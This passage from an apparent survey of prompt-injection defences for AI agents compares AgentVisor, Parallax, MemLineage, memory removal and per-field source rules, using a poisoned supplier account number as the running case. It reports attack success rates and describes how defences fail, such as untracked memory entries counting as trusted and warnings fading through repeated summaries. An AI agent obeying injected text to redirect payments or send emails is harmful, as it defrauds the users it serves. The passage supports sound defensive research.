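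With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the most effective attack succeeded 45.1% of the time without a defence and 0.7% with AgentVisor. The other six attacks succeeded only 2–4% of the time on the undefended agent, so they are a weak test of the defence. The agent completed 85% of ordinary tasks with or without the auditor, but the auditor raised the average time per task from 6.5 to 9.1 seconds. Under attack, the agent completed 67% of tasks when it could revise blocked calls, compared with 13% when the auditor could only block them.

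The wrong payment could pass all three checks. The agent is allowed to pay suppliers, the employee asked for this payment, and the account number may already be in the record of earlier calls because the agent has retrieved it from memory. The auditor has a better chance of catching the attack when the agent saves the number, since a question about delivery times gives no reason to change bank details. But if the agent's standing instructions include keeping supplier records current, the save looks legitimate too. Ying and colleagues did not test attacks that pass through memory from one session to another.

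In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) goes further and assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely. The agent runs in a process that can only propose actions to a separate program. That program applies fixed rules, then a pattern matcher and a classifier. Unclear cases can go to a model that sees only the proposed action and its content, and finally to a person. If nobody answers within five minutes, the program refuses the action.

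Fokou bypassed the agent and sent 280 harmful tool calls straight to the checker. It blocked 98.9% of them with no false alarms at its default setting, and all of them at its strictest. This is good evidence that the checker doesn't depend on the agent's own caution. But the test doesn't cover delayed attacks, because it leaves out the steps by which a false statement enters memory and later changes a payment. The classifier also adds about 1.9 seconds per action and wrongly flags some ordinary emails and file changes. Operators can turn it off for those types of action and send them to the model instead.

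Fokou argues that judging each action separately protects against conversations that gradually wear down an agent's caution. That is plausible, but a checker that can't see the history also can't compare the new account number with the old one. Parallax labels data by sensitivity to prevent leaks, but doesn't label it by reliability. The system can undo some actions by restoring saved files, but this can't recall a bank transfer. Fokou recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems, such as the supplier payment.

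### Recording where memories came from

MemLineage keeps a record of each memory's origin. Every entry has a digital signature that identifies its writer, and the system drops entries from unregistered writers. A signature alone would not help in the supplier case, because the agent itself saves the false number. MemLineage therefore also records which earlier material influenced each entry, and calculates a risk level from it:

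risk(c) = the highest risk(p) among sources p with w(p, c) > τ

Here c is the new entry, p is a source, and the weight w(p, c) measures how much p influenced c, from 0 to 1. The threshold τ determines which sources count. Trusted material has risk 0 and outside web pages have risk 3. The simplest version gives a weight of 1 to everything the agent had retrieved when it wrote the entry.

In the supplier case, the saved number would inherit risk 3 from the website and still have it a week later. The agent could use the record to answer a question about delivery times, but a check on sensitive actions would block the payment. MemLineage addresses the supplier attack most directly among these designs.

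Ouyang and Hou also tested MemLineage across two sessions. In the first, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document and saved the summary. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and could send an email that the attacker wanted sent. GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in five of 20 runs without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. For GPT-5.4 mini, the counts were two of ten and none of ten. With samples this small, the true rate for GPT-5.3-Codex with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%. MemLineage is fast, taking about 0.2 milliseconds to write an entry and 0.7 milliseconds to check eight retrieved entries. A more selective version, in which another model estimates the weights, needs an extra model call for each entry.

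The protection fails if the record of sources is incomplete. By default, MemLineage treats an entry with no recorded source as trusted, so an attack succeeded when the software failed to record that an entry came from untrusted text. Repeated summarising can also remove the warning. If the first summary has a weight of 0.9 and each later one has 0.7 times the weight of the one before, the fifth has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. This is below a threshold of τ = 0.3, so the untrusted source no longer counts. Stricter settings fix these cases, but refusing every sensitive action based on an entry with no recorded source also blocks actions based on a reminder that the user gave the agent directly.

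A simpler option is to stop the agent from reading its memory. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* tested this on nine open models, and attack success fell to 0% in eight. None of the six defences in that experiment stopped the agent from saving the attacker's instruction. In a further test, three models that could not recall the instruction found the original document again, and attacks on them succeeded in 32.5–97.5% of runs. An agent that could not look up the supplier's account might likewise return to the website and find the same false number.

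In scripted tests by Ouyang and Hou, removing memory stopped all three attacks but also prevented all four ordinary tasks that relied on memory. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* found no loss on its ordinary task, but that task was to draft an email, which an agent can do without recalling anything.

### Checking important values against an independent source

All of these designs can let a false fact through if the agent needs that kind of fact for its task. One reply is to let outside text inform the agent without letting it decide high-stakes details. MemLineage can do this with a rule for each detail of a tool call. For a payment, the rule might accept an account number only from a trusted bill or a new request by the user:

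| Where the account number comes from | What MemLineage does |
|---|---|
| A trusted bill | Allows the payment |
| A web page, while a trusted bill gives a different number | Uses the bill's number and records the change |
| Only a web page | Refuses the payment |

Rules for individual details of an action preserve more useful work than refusing every sensitive action once untrusted text is present. In 13 scripted actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material, these rules allowed nine of the legitimate actions and blocked the attacker's value in all 13. The blanket refusal allowed none of the legitimate actions.

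Ouyang and Hou also tried the rules with a live model on six banking cases from AgentDojo, after making the agent trust instructions in tool results. The attack succeeded in all six cases without a defence and in none with the rules, while the number of completed tasks rose from two to four. However, the researchers gave the system the correct payment details from the benchmark's data. A real firm would have to connect the agent to an accounting system or another trustworthy source.

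The second source must also be independent. If the attacker has broken into the supplier's email as well as its website, the invoice may contain the same false account number. Even without an attacker, automatic replacement would send the payment to the supplier's old account if the supplier really had changed banks. When two sources disagree, MemLineage can instead refer the case to the user, who can phone the supplier.

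### How much usefulness to give up

Some tasks cannot be completed with a plan fixed in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the example of a task whose steps appear in the untrusted material itself. An agent asked to follow the instructions on a supplier's returns page has to let that page influence what it does. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), most published defences cannot support tasks that depend on what the agent reads, and 33 of the 41 defences it reviewed require extra computation.

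A developer can limit the loss by restricting only consequential actions. AgentSys runs its validator only on tools that change something, and MemLineage allows ordinary use of untrusted memories. A firm could let its agent read and summarise any website but require a second source for account numbers. This would leave most research tasks unaffected, but the agent could still accept a false delivery date.

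*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that researchers have measured how much designs like CaMeL reduce an agent's usefulness mainly by the share of tasks it completes. That figure doesn't show how often a person has to approve an action. For example, two designs could complete the same number of payments, but one that requires approval only when an account has changed would take less of the employee's time than one that requires it for every payment.
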